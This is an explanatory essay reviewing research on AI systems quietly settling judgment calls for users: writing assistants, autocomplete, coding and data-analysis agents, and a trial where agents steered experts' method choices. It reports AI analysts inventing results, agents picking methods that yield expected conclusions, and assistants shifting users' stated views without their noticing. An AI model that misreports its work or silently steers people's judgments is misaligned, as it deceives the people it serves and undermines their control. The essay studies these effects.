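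After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool. The benchmark does not measure a model's overall capability, whether it completes tasks or how well users fare, and the paper is not an argument against using AI at work. The clarification puts the loss at roughly 19–34% for strong models, which matches the paper's figures for its five best models, and at under 1% for Python. It also notes that the experiment used a simplified set-up, whereas commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools.

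These qualifications are reasonable. Few people would split and merge the same ledger ten times without looking at it, and the 25% is a loss of similarity, not a count of wrong words. Microsoft does not retract the finding that errors can accumulate. However, newer models probably lose less than these figures suggest, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a more recent benchmark, tests whether agents preserve the rest of an Office file when they edit part of it. Its scores aren't comparable with those from DELEGATE-52, but they show that a nearly correct file can still fail, as Codex scored 90 out of 100 on several of the easy tasks without passing the strict check.

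DELEGATE-52 shows that a document can end up very different from the version its owner last read, even though all her instructions were reversible and harmless. It does not measure silent delegation directly, because a corrupted figure is an error rather than a judgment call.

### Software that edits unasked

In all of these cases the user asked for something, but writing software also offers text that nobody requested. In *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing*, Woo, Yu and Guo (2025) discovered this by accident while studying how Hong Kong secondary students use chatbot text when writing an article in English. They analysed screen recordings from 25 students and counted 266 edits, 56 (21%) of which involved no chatbot. Thirty of these came from the predictive text on Apple's iPad keyboard and 26 from Google Docs, which corrected spelling and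 grammar or predicted the next words. The students had meant to use their own words, but their misspellings and half-finished words triggered the suggestions.

Woo and colleagues call these contributions unsolicited and see a potential threat to students' control over their writing. That seems somewhat too strong. Neither program changed the text until a student clicked on a suggestion or pressed the tab key, so the students knew they were accepting something. Four students accounted for all 30 Apple edits. The next-word predictions are more troubling than the spelling corrections because they propose what a sentence should say when the student may not have decided yet.

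YouTube changed people's videos without asking them. According to *YouTube secretly used AI to edit people's videos*, a BBC report (Germain, 2025), the musician Rick Beato noticed that his hair looked strange in a recent video and wondered whether he was imagining it. His friend Rhett Shull found similar oddities in his own videos, and other users had been complaining since at least June 2025. YouTube then confirmed that it was experimenting on some of its short videos, using "traditional machine learning technology" to reduce blur and noise, and compared this with what a smartphone does while recording. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that phone owners can decide which features to turn on, and that machine learning is a branch of AI.

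The case fails all three tests for explicit delegation. The creators didn't know about the processing, hadn't chosen it, and could barely see the changes without a side-by-side comparison. How sharp a picture should look is also a judgment call. Shull said that he would have sharpened his videos himself if he had wanted them that way, and worried that the result would make his audience trust him less. Beato was more relaxed and only praised the company. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* reported that, after weeks of criticism, YouTube said it was building an opt-out. Creators who know about the processing could then refuse it, but YouTube would still be deciding for everyone else.

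### Which "execution" choices are judgment calls?

A coding agent makes far more decisions than a video filter, and its user has usually invited it to make them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done. Execution decisions concerned how to do it, such as which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

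What Anthropic calls "execution" includes much more than steps that the instruction or the facts already determine, so people who delegate it may also be delegating decisions that matter. The location of a fault usually determines which file to change, but the language for a new program is often a judgment call, because it affects who will be able to maintain it later. The treatment of an incomplete payment record is often a judgment call too, since a program could stop, skip the record or estimate the missing amount, and a competent programmer might defend any of the three.

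The 80% figure doesn't measure how many of Claude's choices were judgment calls, how many the users would have cared about, or how many they knew about. Someone who lets Claude pick the commands has usually delegated that explicitly, but may not know that the program skips incomplete records. Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions, such as what counts as done, which is a judgment call in most projects.

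The amount of output makes such choices hard to find. A typical session has about four rounds, and Claude writes an average of 2,400 words in each, so a session can produce more text than this kind of user would read closely. Long stretches of unsupervised work don't necessarily mean the user is careless, though. Anthropic found that each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and that experts succeeded more often. Experts may give more precise instructions that leave fewer gaps.

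The share of sessions devoted to writing and data analysis roughly doubled over the period, from about 10% to 20%. In data analysis, choices about method can determine the results.

### When the method changes the conclusion

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts almost 5,000 times on three datasets. One question was whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Each analyst received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose how to clean the data, which factors to adjust for and what statistical model to fit. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected about a third of the runs as invalid, for example because the analyst had invented its results.

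The remaining valid runs still produced conflicting results, including both positive and negative estimates when the analysts studied whether watching more television news goes with a tighter link between people's ideology and their policy positions. Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to choices such as how many factors to adjust for, how to calculate the standard errors and whether to combine survey years. Most of these choices would count as execution under Anthropic's definitions, but they also require judgment, and some of them reversed the result.

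Human researchers disagree in the same way. When 29 teams analysed the red-card data in an earlier study, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. But a person who asks an agent may see only one answer, and may not know that another run could have given the opposite one. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found that agents reached different conclusions from the same data, and recommends running any analysis on models from at least two providers, but it tested only one task and did not let the models revise their code.

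A checklist of the usual choices would help, but it would miss some. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues compared the analysts' choices with a fixed list, about a third of 1,120 items were not on it. In one example, an unlisted decision shifted the conclusion.

Many choices of method make little difference to the result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each analyse 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. The agents used a wide variety of methods, but their estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Giving the agents an anti-immigration researcher's outlook changed their methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. These results may differ from those of Bertran and colleagues because the agents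 tried many statistical models in each run, an average of 53 for Claude Code, so no single choice had much effect.

The decision that mattered was how to turn the estimates into a verdict at the end. An analyst needs a rule for this, such as calling the hypothesis supported if four out of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code went from supporting it in 10% of runs to 90%, mainly by leaving out the decision rule. Its estimates hardly changed. The person who wrote that prompt had asked for a favourable answer, so "silent delegation" better describes the position of a colleague who received only the verdict.

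An agent can also favour a conclusion even when the prompt doesn't encourage it. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents identical numbers under different labels, in 1,800 runs. In the medical task, the agents used 20,000 synthetic health records to judge whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang called the exposure alcohol in some runs, COVID-19 vaccination in others and "exposure X" in the rest. In an earlier, separate test, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

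The records contained a real harmful effect, which an agent would find if it adjusted for patients' characteristics before the exposure. Also adjusting for later clinic visits and medication would make the effect look weaker or disappear. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with the later variables in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs, compared with 40% and 72% for GLM-5.2. Yang found a similar pattern when the same election data were labeled as coming from either Venezuela or the United States, and when the same military forecast concerned either Turkey and Cyprus or China and Taiwan. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, as it never preferred an analysis with the later variables in the medical task, and its yes-or-no conclusions barely depended on the label except in the election task.

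An agent's prior belief can thus bias choices that look purely technical. This can be rational, since anyone who knows the research on vaccines has good reason to distrust a surprising result. But Yang also built a dataset with no real effect, in which adjusting for the later variables created a false one. On that dataset, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 sometimes preferred to adjust for those variables when the exposure was alcohol, but never when it was vaccination. A consistent view about the right method for each exposure would not produce this reversal. Yang treats it as suggestive evidence that some agents choose the method that gives the answer they expect. The datasets were synthetic, and no user was there to challenge the agents as they worked.

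The analyst could face the same problem with her dropouts. If her agent expects job training to raise earnings, it may readily exclude the people who quit, and she would see only a figure that looks fine. More precise instructions would help. When Yang told GLM-5.2 that the target was the total effect of the exposure, the share of vaccination runs that found harm rose from 12% to 28%. Pointing out that the visits and medication came after the exposure raised it to 46%, still far below the 100% for alcohol. But a user can give such an instruction only if she already knows that those variables require a decision.

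## Does knowing about AI edits make people judge them?

An obvious remedy for silent delegation is to tell people what the AI system did. If the analyst had known that her assistant had changed "may save money" to "will save money", she could have weighed the change before sending her report. But people can know about AI edits in three ways.

- Awareness of the source means knowing that an AI system wrote or edited the text.
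- Awareness of the changes means knowing which words it altered.
- Awareness of the effect means knowing what the alterations do to the meaning, for example that a possible saving now sounds certain.

The analyst knows the edits come from an AI because she asked for its help, but she has to compare the two drafts to find them. Even then, she may notice that "may" has become "will" and think it is just a tidier way to say the same thing. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024), a conceptual paper on software design, similarly distinguishes among AI choices that users fail to notice. Some are hidden, some are visible but easy to overlook, and some don't look like choices because the software presents the result as inevitable or true.

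Whether a warning is general or specific also matters. "AI tools often make claims sound more certain" warns the analyst about changes in meaning, but she would still have to work out whether and where this happened in her report.

### Writers who were free to edit

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on political writing in the UK. In the first, 1,501 adults each responded to three propositions, on issues such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then received the rating, the list or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph. The participants had to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then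 say which version they would rather use to explain their views to someone.

This study tested what writers do when they know that an AI system produced a paragraph but nothing points out how it differs from the one they just wrote. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

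A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from. With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. Their paragraphs also seemed 23.4 points more informative. Röttger and colleagues call such differences distortions. The figures reflect the writers' edits and exclude cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, so they cover text the writers were willing to use.

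The model distorted the weakest writing most. Writers whose paragraphs sounded unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained 2.6. Distortion was also greater when the model had less to work from. Across the 20 attributes rated on a 0–100 scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one.

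Röttger and colleagues asked the writers the same questions about themselves that the readers answered about them, and found that the readers' impressions were less accurate with AI assistance. This suggests that the AI paragraphs were not simply expressing what the writers had struggled to say. The writers also rated which distortions they would tolerate, on a scale where 50 meant ambivalence. Seeming clearer scored 80.8, and seeming more extreme scored 35.0. Many of them had therefore approved text that tended to have an effect they didn't want.

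### Adding a warning

The second study tested whether ignorance explained this. A new group of 669 writers followed the same procedure, but all except a control group also saw a pop-up warning, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing a version. One group read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant. Another read that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. A third read all four points.

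None of the three warnings significantly changed how often writers edited the AI paragraphs or strictly preferred the AI version. In the control group, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions is unlikely to explain why people prefer AI writing. They also suggest that measures aimed at users cannot stop unwelcome distortions from spreading.

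The evidence for the broader claim about users is weaker. The pop-ups made the writers generally aware of the effect, but they did not mark any words or indicate whether a particular paragraph had become more extreme. A writer could believe the warning, reread the paragraph, see nothing wrong and leave it alone. Each group produced only about 500 paragraphs, so the study could also have missed a change of a few percentage points. No readers rated the paragraphs from this study, so nobody knows whether the writers' edits removed any distortion.

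### Correcting the model instead

In the third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues tried to reduce the distortion before writers saw the AI's text. The models worked from lists of reasons, which had increased apparent extremity the most. The researchers first added 113 words to the models' instructions, explaining that AI assistance makes people seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and telling the models to preserve the writer's stance. The effect was 6.2 points with these instructions and 7.4 without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

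The other method, reranking, worked better. The model wrote ten versions of the paragraph, and software chose the one whose predicted extremity was closest to the writer's own. For version *k*, the gap was

δₖ = |*p*ₖ − 50| − |*q* − 50|

Here *p*ₖ is the stance, from 0 to 100, that readers would probably see in version *k*, and *q* is the stance they would probably see in the writer's own paragraph, estimated from her list of reasons. Since 50 is neutral, a positive gap (*p*ₖ − *q*) means that the AI version is more extreme. The software multiplied the size of the gap by 0.688 if the gap was positive and by 0.448 otherwise, because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. It then chose the version with the lowest result. For example, if *q* is 70, a version at 84 has a gap of 14 and scores 9.6, while a version at 62 has a gap of −8 and scores 3.6, so the software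 would choose the milder one.

Reranking reduced the extremity effect from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also preferred the AI version less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%. The versions that seemed less extreme also lost about a quarter of the added confidence and clarity that writers welcomed. Paragraphs that seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60).

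Writers have practical reasons to like the more distorted text. In the fourth study, which measured trust, 802 readers each received 20p per paragraph and decided how much to give its author, knowing that the sum would triple and that the author could return some of it. They gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the fifth, AI-assisted paragraphs moved the opinions of 7,996 readers 1.41 points further than human ones did, on a 100-point scale. Where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, the gain in trust rose to 2.49p and the gain in persuasion to 2.87 points. Where it had changed them least, the gain in trust was 0.58p and the gain in persuasion disappeared.

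These comparisons don't show that distortion itself increases trust. Röttger and colleagues selected the paragraphs by how much distortion they contained, and weak originals produced more of it, so part of the advantage may come from replacing a poor paragraph with a competent one. Either way, a writer may benefit from a distortion that misleads her readers about what she thinks.

### Scientific abstracts with and without a label

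Participants in these studies lost nothing by approving a paragraph carelessly. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave people a reason to take care. They analysed the work of 297 people with a background in computer science, who each edited three abstracts of published papers. Participants could earn an extra $15 if one of their abstracts, picked at random, persuaded at least two of its three reviewers. Some received the original abstracts, and others received versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the papers. Only some people in each group knew which kind they had.

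The trial directly tested awareness of the source. It could not test awareness of the changes, because GPT-4o had written whole abstracts and there was no earlier draft to compare them with. Hazra and colleagues counted the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited version.

| Average characters changed | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
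|---|---|---|
| Human-written abstract | 310 | 248 |
| AI-written abstract | 245 | 210 |

People edited AI-written abstracts slightly less when they knew that an AI system had written them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion states that disclosure increased editing of these abstracts, but the paper's own figures contradict this. Disclosure had its clearest effect on human-written abstracts, which people edited less when they knew that a person had written them. Among people willing to use AI for writing, those who knew that an abstract came from an AI system edited it noticeably less than those who did not know. People unwilling to use AI edited about as much either way.

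Editors can make fewer changes and still produce a better result. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the edited AI abstracts when the editor knew the source and 70.6% when the editor did not. The gap may be due to chance (*p* = 0.081), but it is a reason not to treat the amount of editing as a measure of judgment. One participant said in an interview, "I still double check anything from AI", and a careful check can end with no changes.

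When abstracts had no label disclosing their source, people with bachelor's or master's degrees changed AI-written ones less than human-written ones, while people with doctorates changed the AI-written ones more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise patterns typical of AI prose, whereas others mistake its fluency for quality. If so, expertise gave people an idea of where to look, which the label did not.

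Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analyzed the keystrokes from this trial to see what kinds of edits people made. They dropped 22 sessions in which participants seemed to have used AI themselves, divided the remaining 869 into 3,941 bursts of editing, and classed each burst as adding text, cutting it, substituting words or restructuring a longer passage. Among people with a master's degree or higher, disclosing that an AI system wrote the abstract lowered the share of restructuring by 16 percentage points and raised the share of substitution by 19. Disclosing that a human wrote it raised restructuring by 11 points and lowered substitution by 18. People with a bachelor's degree or less edited both kinds of abstract in much the same way.

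Da Silva and colleagues attribute the shift to a stigma against AI text. The shift could also be a sensible choice, because substitution did the most to improve weak passages and restructuring did relatively little. The effect on the finished abstracts was small. Hazra and colleagues compared them on 36 measures of style and found no reliable effect of disclosure alone.

### Warnings about biased autocomplete

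A general warning might work better when an AI system consistently leans in one direction. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University and elsewhere tested this in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published in *Science Advances* as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

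In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some had an autocomplete tool built to favour the tests. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept or ignore. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

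In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions and, weeks later, asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some participants read a warning about the tool's bias before they started, and others learned of it immediately after they finished. Neither message reduced the change in their attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, is quoted as saying "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

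Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought the tool was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. The warnings gave them a reason to doubt the tool but didn't identify any suggestion as slanted. The warning after the task came too late to affect what they wrote, though they could still have reconsidered their opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need a warning in the moment, next to the biased suggestion.

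These results concern attitudes, which can change without any delegation. Someone who rejects every suggestion still controls the wording, but the suggestions may have affected what she thinks. The researchers also deliberately made the tool one-sided and measured only short-term effects. An ordinary assistant might have a smaller influence, or one that adds up over months of use.

### Why warnings and labels had so little effect

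One explanation is that people don't notice what the AI system has done. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, and replayed each session on screen to help them remember it. The participants felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. One admitted moving away from a neutral position but was not worried, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". Another read the suggestions in full for the first few sentences, then began pressing the tab key before reaching the end of them.

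People who paid attention could still miss the larger influence. One participant, unsure whether the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, deleted "overall" from the assistant's claim that social media is good for society. The participant used judgment about that word, but the claim still came from the assistant. Bhat and colleagues point out that their participants could choose which suggestions to accept but not which ideas the assistant would raise. A participant who noticed the assistant's slant argued against its points, so the assistant still influenced the essay's topics.

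The pop-up warnings in Röttger and colleagues' second study rule out only one version of this explanation. After reading one, writers knew that an AI system could make them seem more extreme, but they may not have noticed when it did. An average shift of 4.5 points out of 100 is clear across thousands of paragraphs but probably hard to see in a single paragraph.

Another possibility is that people notice the distortion and accept it in exchange for better prose. This fits the reranking results, in which writers liked the AI paragraphs less when they were more faithful and less polished. It also fits people's high tolerance for seeming clearer. But writers who enjoyed the confident style and never noticed the extremity would also have liked the reranked versions less, without knowingly accepting any trade. And when writers said that the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than their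 own did, they weren't saying that they had given up accuracy for style.

The explanation that best fits the editing experiments is that the warnings and labels were too general to act on. A person who knows only that GPT-4o wrote an abstract has no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. A checklist helped Kaliutau's AI judges catch altered claims, which suggests that more specific guidance can work better. But people may behave differently from models, and none of these experiments compared a general warning with a specific one.

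Generality explains the autocomplete results less well, because attitudes shifted even among people who rejected the suggestions. Low stakes may also explain some of the inaction. Röttger and colleagues accept that people might edit more carefully when their reputation or job depends on the text. People editing abstracts could earn a bonus, but it rewarded abstracts that pleased reviewers, which did not necessarily match the editor's own view.

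### What a test of marked changes would have to show

Marking each change, as word processors do when they track revisions, would make people aware of the changes. To test whether this awareness leads people to judge the changes, researchers could give the same edited text to four randomly assigned groups. The first group would see no notice, the second a general warning, the third a mark on every altered word, and the fourth the same marks plus a short note on how each change affects the meaning.

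Comparing the last two groups matters because people can notice a change without recognising its effect. One model that Kaliutau tested mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in its explanation but still approved the rewritten passage, without treating it as a different claim.

The edited text would need to include some planted changes that contradict what the writer means and some that are harmless. To make that possible, writers would have to state their views before they saw the AI version, since on a judgment call "will" may be exactly what one writer intends and wrong for another. The result to look for is an increase in

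*D* = P(reject | the change alters the meaning) − P(reject | the change is harmless)

where each P is the probability that a person rejects a change of that kind. Suppose that people without marks reject 20% of the changes that alter the meaning and 10% of the harmless ones, so that *D* is 10 points. If marks raise these figures to 50% and 40%, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. If the figures become 50% and 10%, *D* rises to 40 points and the marks have helped them to judge. The number of edits alone would not separate these outcomes.

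Marks would also have to work in text that the AI system has heavily rewritten. In Kaliutau's rewrites, typically only about a fifth of the wording outside the planted sentence matched the original. Software that highlighted every difference would colour most of the page, and a change from "often" to "always" would be as hard to find as it is without highlighting. A test of the marks should therefore plant the same change both in an otherwise untouched passage and in a full rewrite.

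The trial would have to last long enough for people to get used to the marks. *TreeWriter* (2026) is a writing tool that highlights AI changes and asks the user to confirm them. One participant in a study of the tool said the highlights made versions easier to compare, but many participants still accepted suggestions without looking closely. The results for *AnchoredAI* (2025), which attaches AI comments to specific passages, are more encouraging. Its users made smaller and more deliberate changes than people using a chat window, who often pasted in whole passages. Smaller changes are not necessarily better, so a trial would still need to measure *D*.

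Researchers could also ask people what each change does before they decide whether to keep it. Someone who answers "this makes me sound more certain than I am" and still keeps the change has knowingly accepted the inaccuracy. If most people did this, marking the edits would make the delegation explicit without making the text more faithful to the writers' views. If the marks also led people to correct the text, independent readers should form impressions closer to the writers' own accounts of what they think.

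Finally, the trial should measure people's opinions before and after, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did. Marks can show only which of the AI system's words are in the text, so they cannot show whether a rejected suggestion changed the writer's mind.

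## Do experts notice when an AI agent settles their judgment calls?

Most people in the experiments on AI-edited writing had no special knowledge of their topic, and experts might do better. Someone who has spent years estimating the effects of public programmes should recognise a judgment call about method and have her own views on it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

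Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that summary. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another, to analyse a dataset with Claude Code. A coin flip decided which side the agent would take on each judgment call, and nobody told the participants. On four decisions about method, they chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

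### The farm-advice programme

The task concerned Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. It would extend the service if the service raised productivity by about 3–4%, but it had not defined productivity. Each participant acted as lead analyst and had to deliver an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. Farms chose whether to join, so simply comparing those that did with those that didn't could mislead.

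Getting from the data to the estimate required four choices of method. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. The agreement rates come from a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | The two options | Participants who chose the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
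| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much each produces | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

A competent analyst could defend either option in every row. Yield per hectare is a familiar measure of how well a farm uses its land, but advice to buy more fertiliser could raise it without leaving the farmer any better off. Yield per unit of cost accounts for the fertiliser bill, though a farm can raise it by spending less and growing less. Equal weights suit a cooperative because they treat every member alike, but weighting by production is better if the board cares most about the total harvest.

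Difference-in-differences compares the change on enrolled farms from before to after they joined with the change on other farms over the same period. This cancels out lasting differences between the groups, such as better soil, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the service. The other method compares the groups' productivity levels and adjusts for measured differences between them. It doesn't need that assumption, but it cannot adjust for unrecorded differences, such as the ambition of farmers who sign up for advice.

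The data are most informative about the farms that took the advice. But the board is considering extending the service to all members, and those that didn't take the advice might benefit less. An estimate covering all members fits the board's question better but requires more guesswork.

The fifth decision was what to recommend. When an estimate is close to the board's threshold and its confidence interval covers both sides, there are reasonable arguments for extending the service and for ending it. Participants could also propose a one-year trial as a compromise. According to 新智元, each of the four earlier choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, so a single choice could move an estimate across the threshold.

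### Why the researchers used a coin

For each participant, a separate coin flip determined which way the agent leaned on each of the five decisions. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the assigned lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and let it change its mind if the evidence clearly went against that view.

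Agreement between an expert and an agent is weak evidence that the agent influenced the expert, because both may have the same good reasons. If 80% of analysts would choose difference-in-differences unaided, an agent that always recommends it will agree with 80% of them without having influenced anyone. A coin flip can instead decide which option the agent recommends, since the coin has no connection to the merits of either option or to the analyst's training. If analysts' choices then follow the coin more than chance would explain, the agent's advocacy must be the cause.

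The flip rate measures how closely they follow it. For a decision between options A and B, it is

*F* = P(choose A | lean A) − P(choose A | lean B)

The first term is the probability that a participant chooses A when the agent leans towards A, and the second is the same probability when the agent leans towards B. If the lean has no effect, the two are equal and *F* is zero. If participants always follow the agent, *F* is 1, or 100 percentage points. Herdağdelen and colleagues averaged the rate over the four decisions, weighting each equally, and got 72 points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

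This result and the 86% agreement describe the same behaviour. When half the leans go each way and everyone picks either A or B, the share of choices that match the lean is

½·P(choose A | lean A) + ½·P(choose B | lean B) = ½ + *F*/2

so a flip rate of 72 points gives 50 + 72/2 = 86%. Suppose that 90% of participants choose A when the agent favours A, and 18% when it favours B. The flip rate is 90 − 18 = 72 points. The share who go along with the agent is 90% in the first group and 82% in the second, which averages 86%.

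Assuming nobody picks an option merely to oppose the agent, the flip rate means that on 72% of decisions, the participant would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way. On the remaining 28%, the participant would have made the same choice regardless, and the lean matched that choice half the time by chance, which accounts for 14 of the 86 points.

Agreement can also be misleading when the leans are unbalanced. If 80% of analysts choose A whatever the agent recommends, and 60% of the agents lean towards A, then 56% of choices will match the lean, even though the flip rate is zero. The flip rate is one of several possible measures of whether a person's own judgment affected an outcome, but it separates influence from coincidence.

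### The four registered results

The researchers named four quantities in their analysis plan, which they registered on the Open Science Framework, a public site where scientists can commit to their methods in advance.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's lean | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Choosing a final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
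| Making a recommendation that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The second and third results were not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that the agent's preferred recommendation directly affected what participants recommended. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. 新智元 reports the researchers' explanation that the estimate was by then either above or below the board's threshold, which left little to judge. This test was also weaker than the one for analytical decisions, because each participant made four of those but only one recommendation. With 50 people, a real effect of 17 points could be hard to detect.

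But the agent could affect the recommendation without arguing for it, because its earlier leans had shaped the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each participant's recommendation using only the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions. They correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The improvement amounts to about ten people at most, and the analysis was not one of the four registered ones, so it needs repeating with new participants. Still, the result is consistent with how the task works. If analysts adopt the agent's choices, and those choices move the estimate by as much as the threshold itself, the coin flips will affect the advice that reaches the board.

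The last row of the table covers the 38 cases, out of roughly 200 analytical decisions, in which the participant stated a preference before the agent did. Participants changed their preference 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One participant spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before asking Claude Code to build the model. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. The participant replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

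This is the most surprising of the registered results, because one would expect people to defend a view they had already stated. It also depends on the fewest observations. The agent opposed the participant in only some of the 38 cases, so the 60% is at most a couple of dozen switches.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants explained in writing why they had chosen each option over its alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. Most accurately recalled what they had decided, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely theirs.

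Following the agent did not make people less confident either. They rated their confidence in their recommendation from 0 (about as good as a coin toss) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who followed the agent on all four analytical decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the paper, adds that no participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's views.

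These answers don't prove that the experts were fooling themselves, as some coverage has suggested. The agent stated its view in plain words and gave its reasons, the participants were free to argue, and nearly half of them did not rate the recommendation as more their own. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind quoted by 新智元, therefore goes too far in comparing the result to classic subliminal manipulation.

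The survey questions also matter, because researchers asked participants why they chose one option over another, not where the idea had come from. An analyst who writes "I used yield per hectare because the cost data were noisy" has answered the question, even if she first read that argument in the agent's output. Not all the repetition is a sign of copying, since any textbook would give much the same case for difference-in-differences. The near-verbatim answers are harder to explain without the agent.

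Whatever the participants privately believed, someone who reads such an explanation sees a competent argument for a defensible choice, with no sign that an AI system made the argument first. Forgetting probably contributed little to this omission, since these participants answered once the task was over, while those in *The AI Memory Gap* answered a week later. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

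### Older evidence that people deny being influenced

An older study of estate agents, described by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, gives a clearer example of direct denial. Researchers gave the agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the asking price influenced their valuations as much as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

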